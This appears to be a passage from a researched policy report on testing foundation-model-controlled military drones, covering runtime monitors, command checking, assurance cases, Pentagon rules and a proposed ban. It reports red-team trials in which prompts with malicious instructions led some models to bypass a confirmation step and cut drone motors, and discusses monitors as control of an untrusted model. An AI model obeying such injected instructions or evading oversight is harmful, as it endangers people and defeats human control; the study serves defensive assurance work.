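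SABER also looks for vulnerabilities without developing defences, although the red team will tell the platforms' developers what it finds. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a $4 million contract to lead development of physical attacks for the programme. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from the exercises. The programme operates at the Secret level and DARPA has to approve every publication, so the most useful figures may not be made public.

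## Which testing and design methods can still support a claim of safety?

Testers can't predict everything a foundation model will do, but they can still support some safety claims about a drone that carries one. The most dependable methods put a simpler system between the model and the motors, so the claim doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Other methods leave the model in control of the drone and provide weaker evidence, or evidence about a narrower question.

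### A monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a backup controller when the complex one is about to break a stated limit. The Department of Defense describes this as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, with the authority to bring the system to a safe condition.

Suppose engineers remove the survey drone's state machine and install a language model that takes a commander's orders and outputs a speed and direction. They keep the braking code as the backup controller. Several times a second, the monitor calculates how much room the drone would need to stop, and it switches to the backup when this condition holds:

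d ≤ vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here d is the measured distance to the boundary and v is the speed towards it. As before, t is the delay, a is the weakest braking and e is the position error, but t now includes the wait until the monitor's next check. With the survey drone's numbers, the monitor takes over 70 metres from the boundary if the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, and 27.5 metres from it at 10 metres per second, so a slower drone can work closer to the boundary.

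The drone brakes no matter why the model flew towards the boundary. The model may have misread the order, or someone may have planted a backdoor in its training data. Testers can therefore prove that the switch works and measure the brakes, as they did for the survey drone, without predicting the model's output. That evidence still holds for a new version of the model, as long as the drone's weight, brakes and delays stay the same.

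A height limit works the same way, with vertical speed in place of v. For a no-fire area, the monitor has to control weapon release. In an invented example, if the weapon can miss by up to 40 metres, its blast reaches 60 metres and the position error is 10 metres, the monitor should block any shot aimed within 110 metres of the area. This is harder when the drone itself is the munition. It can't turn away late in its dive, so the monitor has to take over before then.

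Fast aircraft need a gentler handover than a sudden switch. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position and speed. It then calculates a margin:

margin = min(h during the manoeuvre, h_b at the end)

The value h shows how far the aircraft stays from the nearest limit, and the formula uses its lowest value. The value h_b shows how far inside a known safe condition, such as level flight, the aircraft finishes. Suppose an aircraft is diving towards a floor of 1,000 metres and a pull-out now would bottom out at 1,150 metres. If it finishes comfortably in level flight, the margin is 150 metres. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes the two commands, which in the simplest form looks like this:

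command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and 1 at the limit. When λ is 0.5, a pilot command that would produce 1 g and a pull-out command that would produce 5 g combine to make the aircraft pull 3 g.

The guarantee depends on measurements that may be wrong. If jamming shifts the drone's measured position by 200 metres, the monitor will calculate correctly from the wrong position and brake too late. The Department of Defense also considers it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary when many quantities affect it at once. The backup action must also be safe wherever the drone is. Stopping is a good response at the edge of a test range but dangerous on a railway crossing. Testers should also count how often the monitor intervenes, because a drone that keeps braking at the boundary can stay safe without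 completing its mission.

A monitor can't check whether a drone is heading for the right truck. Suppose the commander means one truck and the model sends the drone to another, 300 metres away. The monitor finds no violation, because the drone is inside its boundary, at a permitted height and clear of the no-fire area. To detect the mistake, the monitor would need a recogniser, which is another learned component, to match the commander's description to a camera image. That recogniser might catch some errors if it makes different mistakes from the model, but nobody can verify it the way they can verify a braking formula.

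### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on a real fighter, using safety limits of this kind and pilots on board. The fighter, the X-62A or VISTA, is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept experimental controllers.

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces the work to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Eight companies entered dogfighting software in its AlphaDogfight Trials, and in 2020 the best entry beat an expert human pilot. Flights on the X-62A began in 2022. The software controlled the aircraft in multiple sorties, but the opponents were simulated, so there was no risk of colliding with them.

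*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the precautions for a planned flight in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, but the testers didn't rely on it alone. A safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time, and a human would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range. Minimum and maximum heights would keep it away from the ground. The team would plan every scenario, run it in simulation first, and fly only in good visibility.

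Singletary and colleagues tested their monitoring software on the X-62A in September 2024, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The software enforced limits on g-forces and height and kept the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary set in software. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the software prevented it every time. Because a human was flying, the tests are evidence about the monitoring software and not about a learned controller. The pilot was a good stand-in for a misbehaving network, though a network could change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick. Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so most of the support for the safety claim comes from the mathematics.

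*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar monitor that supervised a neural network in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. Developers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. The aircraft received only three commands: throttle, roll rate and g-force. Supervising this network is much easier than supervising a foundation model. Each command is a number with a known range, and engineers have equations for what it does to the aircraft. The main dangers are the ground, other aircraft and excessive g-forces, all of which a monitor can measure. There is usually a simple backup, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and a pilot can take over if that fails.

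The X-62A's record is good evidence that people can safely fly a controller they don't fully understand, but it provides little evidence about whether such a controller would choose the right target. A drone that takes orders in English has no pilot on board, and it can make its worst mistake, striking the wrong target, without exceeding any physical limit.

Later programmes should come closer to the harder case. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DARPA plans to study air combat with several learned agents that have incomplete information, as part of its AI Reinforcements project. The paper also describes a team that trained a new type of network for live flight in six months, which could take years in the earlier programme. Faster training produces more versions to test, so evidence that remains valid from one version to the next becomes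 more valuable.

### A fixed list of commands

Designers can also limit the commands a model can issue. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a language model plans flights for a simulated drone using only a fixed list of commands. Given the instruction "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", it outputs takeoff(5) and forward(3), which ordinary software carries out. The model writes the whole plan at once and is used again during the flight only if a command fails.

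A separate layer checks each movement. It aborts any command that would cross the geofence and changes any height outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted height. Both checks are plain geometry, so testers can verify them without the model. Changing the height seems risky, though. If a commander orders 120 metres to clear a 110-metre mast and the limit is 100, the drone will fly at 100 metres, a height that nobody chose and that is too low to clear the mast. Rejecting the order would be safer.

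Uysal and colleagues tried 108 orders but treated the work as preliminary and published no success rates. They found that an unnoticed failure in one step can cause the rest of the mission to fail. The plan may also be out of date by the time the drone carries it out, for example because the target has moved.

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) treat the model as an untrusted commander. The model can choose from 98 commands, and a server checks each one, in a median of 0.12 milliseconds, before it reaches the drone. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers told models to fly outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the attempt in the other 62, and no aircraft crossed the geofence.

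By the formula for clean trials, 62 successful blocks would still allow a failure rate of up to 4.7%. But the block is ordinary code that compares coordinates with a boundary, so testers can read it and try points on both sides of the line. The trials only have to confirm what the code already shows. Testers have no similar way to check the 48 refusals, and a differently worded order might have led those models to try.

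For the most dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, the server also required confirmation. It sent the model a one-time code with a description of the consequences, and it acted only if the model sent the code back. When the researchers put malicious instructions in the prompt, some models returned the code and cut the motors. Grok 4.20 did this in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and in none with it on. The limits on height, speed and position held every time. A confirmation step can therefore catch an accidental command, but a model that follows malicious instructions can complete the step itself unless a person has to confirm through a channel the model can't use.

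The checks themselves had faults. The emergency-stop command could cut the motors without a code, although the ordinary command to cut them required one. The programmers also confused heights above sea level with heights above the take-off point, and on five occasions this turned an order to fly 20 metres above home into one to fly underground. So the "verified" commands need testing too. The team has since fixed both problems. It designed its own attacks and ran them in simulation, and its flights with real drones were demonstrations in which a safety pilot held a radio override.

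### Valid commands with the wrong meaning

Suppose a drone accepts only three commands: go to a place, hold there, or strike a numbered target from the recogniser's list. An operator has to confirm each one. Even then, a command can pass every check and still not be what the commander wanted. Ramos Silva and Burke write that their server "cannot guarantee the commander's intent".

| What the commander meant | Valid command | What went wrong | Could the operator notice? |
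|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the truck at the crossroads | Strike target 7 | Target 7 is a different truck | Yes, if the screen shows both trucks |
| Strike the truck at the crossroads | Strike target 4 | Target 4 is a bus with the label "truck" | From the picture, but not from the label |
| Strike the truck once it leaves the village | Strike target 2 | The model dropped the condition | Yes, by comparing the command with the order |
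| Hold at Line Bravo | Hold at Bravo | The drone has yesterday's coordinates for Bravo | Probably not |
| Strike the truck now | Strike target 2 | A bus pulls up after the operator confirms | Only if the operator is still watching and can cancel |

The operator needs to see the original order and the camera image. A summary written by the model may repeat the model's mistake.

Confirmation reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. If the model picks the wrong target in 2% of orders and operators catch 80% of those mistakes, 0.4% of orders, or one in 250, still go through with the wrong target. Operators may also catch fewer mistakes over time, since Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates rise as a system becomes more reliable and as approving becomes routine. They want units to record each rejection and the reason for it. But a low number of rejections may mean either that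 the model is accurate or that the operator is inattentive. Testers can find out which by inserting wrong commands at random during exercises and counting how many the operator stops.

### Building an assurance case

Someone has to explain why all this evidence justifies a claim about the drone in service. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define an assurance case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a claim is true. Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. Their top-level claim for any system is that, within its defined scope, it will do what people intend without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in use. No test could establish that directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims. Here are two for the drone, with invented evidence:

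| | Boundary | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drone will not cross its boundary at up to 20 m/s in winds up to 10 m/s | The drone will strike the truck the commander meant at least 99% of the time |
| Evidence | A proof of the switching code, braking flights, and 60 flights in which testers ordered the model to cross | 299 varied trials without a wrong strike |
| Argument | Every command to the motors passes through the monitor, which brakes in time whatever the model outputs | The trials resemble real missions closely enough for the result to hold |
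| Stated doubt | Jamming could push the position error above 10 metres | Real missions will bring new scenes, decoys and wordings |
| Response | Test with jamming, and land if two position sensors disagree | Restrict the missions, require confirmation and retest after each update |

The boundary claim is much stronger than the target claim, even though the target claim has nearly five times as many trials, because its argument depends on code that testers can read and brakes they can measure. The argument for the target claim depends on the trials resembling the missions, which testers have no good way to show. Richard and colleagues consider the argument connecting evidence to a claim the weak point for agents in general. A programme can collect all the evidence its rules require and still have no good reason to expect the system to behave the same way in service.

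A written assurance case gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, but writing them down doesn't make them true. The reviewer should be independent, because the people who write the case usually want the system approved. The Department of Defense warns that these cases take a lot of work, can become very complicated, and don't provide an easy way to calculate overall confidence. Kapusta and colleagues add that any declaration of assurance should depend on continued monitoring and retesting.

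### Four narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't support broad claims about how an agent will behave. They think testers can still support some narrower claims if the methods mature. They did no experiments, so their proposal is closer to a research plan than a list of proven techniques. They name four kinds.

A bounded mission envelope limits a safety claim to a stated role and set of conditions, such as finding vehicles in open desert by day. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they declare which roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Testers can then measure coverage against the declared conditions rather than everything that could happen. However, a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance than a road, and an enemy has no reason to stay within the description. A drone also needs a way to detect that it has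 left the envelope. A clock and a map can enforce limits on time and place, but no simple sensor can enforce a condition that no civilians are present.

Testers can also claim that the drone follows certain rules along its whole path, and support this claim by searching its logs for forbidden steps. The search doesn't depend on how the model words its plans, so it still works after someone replaces the model.

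Executable constraints are rules that software enforces when the model's output becomes an action, as the geofence does. They seem the most useful of the four for drones, because so many limits on a drone are physical. Some researchers instead write rules that an agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability, which is a weaker guarantee. Either way, the rule has to be precise. Engineers can't prove that a drone will "protect the convoy", but they may be able to prove that it never fires within 500 metres of one.

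Finally, testers can measure how much results vary. They repeat a task with the same version, settings and starting memory, and report the range of results. For example, a search might take between 12 and 15 minutes in 95% of runs. If searches later start taking 20 minutes, something has changed. Testers should measure each scenario separately, because an average can hide a scenario with unstable results. A drone that succeeds every time in nine scenarios and half the time in the tenth has an average success rate of 95%.

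### Certifying one task at a time

Armies qualify soldiers for one task at a time, and the Department of Defense suggests doing the same with autonomous systems. Under task-based certification, a drone might first qualify to survey an area, later to follow a vehicle, and only much later to strike one. Testers break each task into smaller parts and measure qualities such as accuracy, time and safety. The certificate supports a claim about that task in conditions like those of the test, and the programme can withhold certificates for tasks without enough evidence. Devising realistic scenarios and good measures for each task takes a lot of time.

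A drone that runs on a foundation model may well attempt a task it isn't certified for if a commander orders it. The drone's list of commands should therefore match its certificates, so that a drone with no certificate for strikes has no strike command.

Since retraining can weaken a model's existing skills, the drone should also have to earn its old certificates again after any retraining.

### Searching for failures and recording decisions

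Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Software can instead concentrate on conditions where the system's behaviour changes. Suppose a simulated drone recognises a truck at dusk from 200 metres but not from 400. The software tries 300 metres, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After five runs, it has located the change to within about 6 metres. Real tools search many conditions at once. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) mentions one called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which helps testers choose relevant cases when there are too many to run.

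The Department of Defense recommends such searches for systems whose inner workings testers can't read, and for deciding what to test on a real range. But the searches work only if the simulation is good enough. Repeated halving assumes there is a single limit, but a foundation model might fail at 230 metres, succeed at 260 and do something different on the next run. The software therefore has to start from many points and repeat its runs.

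A failure that testers can reproduce on the range is solid evidence of a fault, but a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of safety, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them. The share of failures in a search also can't be used to estimate the failure rate in service, because the search software picks cases that are likely to fail.

After a failure, testers need to know where it began. The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means building in tools that record what happens inside the system between sensing and acting. If a drone hits the wrong truck, the log might show that the camera image was clear, the recogniser labelled both trucks correctly and the planner chose the wrong one. The developers then know to work on the planner. The log doesn't show why the planner's network made that choice, and the department acknowledges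 that instrumentation may not make AI components understandable.

Testers also shouldn't accept a system's own report of what it did. Ramos Silva and Burke judged each flight from independent position data and other records. The precaution was sensible because their server at one point reported that missions were complete when they weren't.

Good logs also let engineers replay a run by feeding the system the same recorded data and responses. According to Richard and colleagues, a replay reproduces only what the recorder captured. It can help engineers study one failure, but it doesn't show how the whole system will behave next time.

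### Staged fielding and monitoring in service

Some evidence will exist only after a unit starts using the system. Richard and colleagues therefore regard fielding an agent as a decision that commanders have to keep making. A drone's model could first run without controlling the aircraft while a crew flies it, so that testers can compare the model's choices with the crew's. The model could then fly the drone on unarmed reconnaissance, and later strike targets that an operator has selected. The programme should write down the criteria for each step in advance, or deadlines will probably determine when the drone moves to the next one.

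Monitoring can reveal whether the system has changed since its tests. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the system as testers approved it and regularly give it a sample of inputs from real missions. If the copy and the fielded system respond differently, stored notes or an update may have changed the fielded system's behaviour. The comparison won't reveal a change in the world, though. If the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, both versions may make the same mistake.

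Monitoring is also slow to detect an increase in rare errors. If a drone's rate of wrong strikes doubles from 1% to 2%, a unit needs about 900 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. At four missions a day, that takes more than seven months. This estimate assumes that someone finds out about every wrong strike, but it's possible that nobody will visit the wreck to check what the drone hit.

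Commanders can limit the damage by deciding beforehand when the evidence will stop being valid. Richard and colleagues suggest requiring a new approval after certain events, as aviation and nuclear power do, and giving each remaining doubt a named owner. For the drone's boundary claim, a heavier payload should trigger new braking tests. For the target claim, one wrong strike might justify grounding every drone that uses the same model, because they probably share the fault.

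## What do the rules require, and who does the testing?

A Pentagon programme manager's binding duties come mainly from a directive on autonomous weapons and a manual on operational testing. The directive is overdue for revision, and the manual leaves out generative AI, which includes large language models. Guidebooks also suggest writing an assurance case and certifying a drone one task at a time, but managers don't have to follow this advice.

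### The directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. The weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

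The directive sets no failure rate or number of trials, and it has no separate rules for foundation models. The term "operating state" is also hard to apply to them. The survey drone has four modes, so a tester can see whether an update adds a fifth. For a foundation model, a tester could treat every retrained version as a new state and retest after every update. Or the tester could conclude that retraining has changed none of the drone's states, because they are still "search", "hold" and "strike". The second reading requires much less testing, but it would allow, without a retest, the kind of update that makes a recogniser mistake a lorry with a crane for a tank.

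A revision could settle this. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version by mid-November.

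One dispute about the revision concerns orchestrators. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials apply the directive to the drone or munition, even though the software that commands it may select the target. CSIS wants the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This makes sense for a system like Fury, where testing only the drones would miss the planner's mistakes. But CSIS also wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and could cover a program that decides which drones get fresh batteries.

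The June memorandum also requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can measure how a drone performs in a few such circumstances, but they cannot show that it will cope with all of them. The memorandum called for standard test methods within 120 days, or by 3 October. Officials must submit these methods for review before publication, and some may stay classified.

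### A test manual that leaves out generative AI

DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), is much more specific about what testers need. It distinguishes four sets of data:

| Dataset | Use | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the network, never judging its operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
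| Validation | Tuning the network during development | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Checking the finished network | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic operations | Testers only |

The independent set can't share any items with the other three, and it must include examples unlike the training data. The programme manager has to give testers access to the training data and the network's technical specifications. Testers also help write the contract so that they can obtain the trained parameters. They have to consider the effects of compression in their evaluation, and support monitoring in service and the ability to go back to an earlier version.

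These are good rules for a recogniser with a government-owned set of photographs. But the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department plans to extend the manual to them once test procedures mature. The exclusion covers planners like Fury's and controllers trained by trial and error, like the one that flew a simulated X-62A.

A programme couldn't follow the manual with most closed commercial models, because testers can't compare their independent test set with private training data or keep the test set secret from a vendor that runs the model on its own servers.

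The exclusion doesn't exempt a drone from operational testing, because the broader instruction that the manual implements still applies to weapons the department buys. But that instruction has no procedures for a model whose answers change from run to run. It's also unclear exactly what the exclusion covers. A drone might combine an ordinary recogniser, which the manual covers, with a language model that plans, which it doesn't. A vision-language-action model is harder to classify. Its training on recorded actions looks like supervised learning, which is the manual's main focus. But it usually starts from a generative model, and the manual's glossary defines neither "generative AI" nor "foundation model", so a programme manager could argue for either classification.

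The manual isn't entirely consistent about this. It tells testers to plan for hallucinations, a fault best known in text generators, and defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

### Guidebooks and principles

The department's two developmental guidebooks of 2025 are advisory, so a programme can skip their advice without breaking a rule unless its contract or test plan makes the advice binding. For learned components whose workings testers can't interpret, the guidebooks recommend measures such as runtime monitors and records of what passes between the parts. Much of this advice works as well for a foundation model as for a small recogniser.

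The department's Responsible AI tenets are also weaker than they sound. The six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she points out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

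The department's ethical principles for AI have more force, because the operational test manual requires testers to consider them. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Deciding what to measure is difficult. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommends turning such principles into quantities that testers can assess. For a drone, "equitable" might mean similar error rates in different places. Testers could find, for example, that a recogniser mistakes civilian pickups for armed ones in 1% of scenes in one country and 6% in another, and a commander could act on that difference.

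CNAS also warns of "hidden AI", learned components that users and testers don't know about. It wants contracts to require developers to disclose them, and the department to identify AI systems by the features that make them hard to test instead of relying on what vendors or programme offices report. When the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes which of them involved AI, none answered, which supports the case against relying on such reports.

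### What a weapon review needs from testers

New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

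The reviewers ask, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. For an unguided bomb, they can start with data on how far the bombs land from the aim point. For a drone that picks out a truck from a description, they need to know how often it picks the wrong thing, what it hits instead, and under what conditions. They also need to know what it does when it loses its communications link, and exactly which version the testers used.

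An average error rate is a poor basis for that decision. Suppose testers run a drone through 900 trials in open desert and 100 in towns, and it strikes something other than the intended truck 3 times in the desert and 17 times in towns (the numbers are invented). The average error rate is 2%, but the rate is about 0.3% in the desert and 17% in towns. A lawyer who saw both rates could approve the drone for the desert only, while one who saw only the average might approve it for both settings or for neither.

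Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method or set an acceptable error rate. Foundation models also make it harder to decide what counts as a new weapon. Fitting a larger warhead obviously calls for another legal review. The need for one is easier to overlook after retraining, but if retraining raises the error rate in towns, the original legal conclusion may no longer hold.

Britain also has a general policy for AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their ethical and safe use of AI, and it covers systems throughout their lives. It doesn't replace the weapon review. A named officer is useful when a model changes, because somebody has to answer for keeping it in service, but that officer still needs test results.

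### The department's case for speed

The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the strategy calls for a wartime footing, new development timelines, and measuring new AI by its effect on missions. Under the strategy, vendors' latest models should be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, in which a model may not behave quite as its users intend.

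The argument for this is serious. A unit that waits two years for a counter-drone system may lose people to drones in the meantime, and those losses don't appear in test reports. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution" is far from neutral, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. But CSIS proposes running its experiments in American training exercises, with systematic evaluation of how the systems fail. Its proposal would be a reason to start testing sooner rather than to test less.

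The strategy's effect on Responsible AI is less clear. Defense One (2026) lists Responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove. GAO instead says that Responsible AI has been redefined to mean using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The vendor's published safety results may no longer apply to such models, as with those that Scout AI retrains.

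A memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September also favors speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so some terms may have changed.

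The memo applies only to counter-drone systems, but its rule that a repeat review may be held only if a change creates new risk would be hard to apply if the department extended it to foundation models. An engineer can calculate whether a heavier battery creates new risk, but a retrained network has to be tested to find out. The programme would therefore need the results of a review to decide whether it may hold one. The 10-day limit starts only when the lawyers have their information, and they can insist on good test data first, so it is less of a problem than it looks.

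### How many people are left to check

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing for the whole department. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive), about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

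Each service has an operational test agency that plans and conducts most of its tests, while the director's office reviews plans and reports for programmes on an oversight list. The cut therefore removed reviewers rather than the people who run the tests. It may not have made any particular test worse, but a reviewer with twice as many programmes has less time to notice, for example, that 300 trials came from only 30 scenarios. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons, and questions whether the department can get enough data from vendors to monitor proprietary systems.

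GAO examined a different office, the Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan remained incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

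The department counted 378 uses of AI in February, and the division has three people. The services and agencies do most of the testing themselves, but GAO found that they wanted help. Officials from four of them described problems during the council's absence that more collaboration could have eased.

GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least the first steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. The uncertainty about monitoring is the most worrying for a system that changes while in use, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

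Six of the 10 said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Test teams are supposed to find risks, so these six projects aren't necessarily riskier than the other four, whose teams may have looked less hard. The survey can't show how common these gaps are, because the 10 projects are fewer than 3% of the department's total and GAO relied on officials' own answers. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

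Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons share the concern. In a letter of 21 September, they wrote that agencies seemed to be putting AI adoption and experimentation ahead of governance. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doesn't accept that one must choose between responsibility and speed. He told Military Times that Responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. He has a point, since hitting the wrong target is also an operational failure.

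Meanwhile, responsibility for testing is shifting. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a four-star command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* interprets this to mean that a portfolio office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, while Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority.

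This could put testers closer to the units that use the drones, and a specialist organisation might build expertise that the services lack. But a task force with orders to deploy drones will find it awkward to report that they aren't ready. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders want to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the department buys in quantity. A competition can show which of five drones is best, but all five may still be too dangerous to field. Combat tests drones in real conditions, but it reveals wrong strikes only after they have happened.

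### A drone with a new model every month

Suppose a service has fielded an armed drone that runs on a foundation model, and the vendor delivers a new version of the model every month. Several rules could apply:

| Rule | Does the update trigger it? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Yes, if the change is material | The government must know about the change and approve it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if retraining counts as a change of operating state | The programme and the service's testers |
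| Manual 5000.101 | Only if the update meets criteria that the programme manager wrote, and not for generative AI | The service's operational test agency |
| Weapon legal review | Probably, if the update could change what the drone hits | The service's lawyers |
| Developmental guidebooks | They advise retesting | The programme's developmental testers |

The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. But the official who approves a change doesn't have to wait for new trials, and the memorandum doesn't specify whether a month's retraining counts as "material".

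The directive contains the clearest duty to retest, if the service accepts the stricter reading of "operating state". The directive wouldn't apply to an unarmed survey drone with the same model. Under the manual, the programme manager would write down in advance which changes call for new operational tests, but the manual doesn't cover generative AI. A sensible manager would write such criteria anyway. The criteria could, for example, require a fixed set of regression tests after any change to the parameters, the prompt or the compression, and require the drone to go back to the operational test agency after one new error on a "cease fire" order.

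In practice, the vendor would probably run automated tests and send the results to the programme manager, who would decide whether to call in the service's operational testers. Under Project Agincourt, the testers might come from the joint task force instead. The director's office would be involved only if the drone was on its oversight list.

Whoever runs the tests will have little time. At four flights a day, testers can complete 120 in a 30-day month. If the flights are independent and all succeed, they support a claim of about 97.5% reliability, but by then the next version has arrived. A 99% claim requires 299 flights without a failure, so testers would need to fly ten a day. They could stay at four a day by testing only every third version, but the model would then be 75 days old when the unit received it. That is well over the 30 days that the January strategy allows for new models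 in general, and the programme manager would have to explain the delay.

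## Should generative AI be kept out of weapons until it can be tested?

A programme manager who gets a new model every month and can't test it in time could keep it out of the weapon. Some researchers want governments to require this. Others think a ban would fail or lead to more deaths, and the Pentagon objects to AI companies setting such limits themselves.

### The case for a moratorium

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, wants a ban. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that nobody should use generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Her argument depends on these claims:

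- Generative AI makes things up, and it can't reliably plan or reason about space.
- Nobody can predict when it will go wrong, and some researchers think it always will at times.
- Weapons have to deal with very uncertain situations.
- A technology with unpredictable mistakes doesn't belong where mistakes kill people.

Her example of uncertainty comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis put up a sign in English identifying a plant as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and said the sign was a ruse to protect a biological weapons facility. People still argue about who was right. A planner would have had to ask whether the plant had ever made baby milk, whether anyone could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

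Cummings considers conventional software and older machine learning dependable for skills, such as keeping a drone level, and for following rules, such as staying inside an area. Drones can't yet cope when no rule fits. In 2023, a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and delays prevented its remote crew from stepping in. Some developers hope generative AI will supply the missing judgement, but Cummings thinks it would only add to the uncertainty.

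Most of her figures are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. With little human help, it planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. In another study, it found routes 10.3% of the time, and 14.7% when the researchers had it visualise a grid. She also cites hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis.

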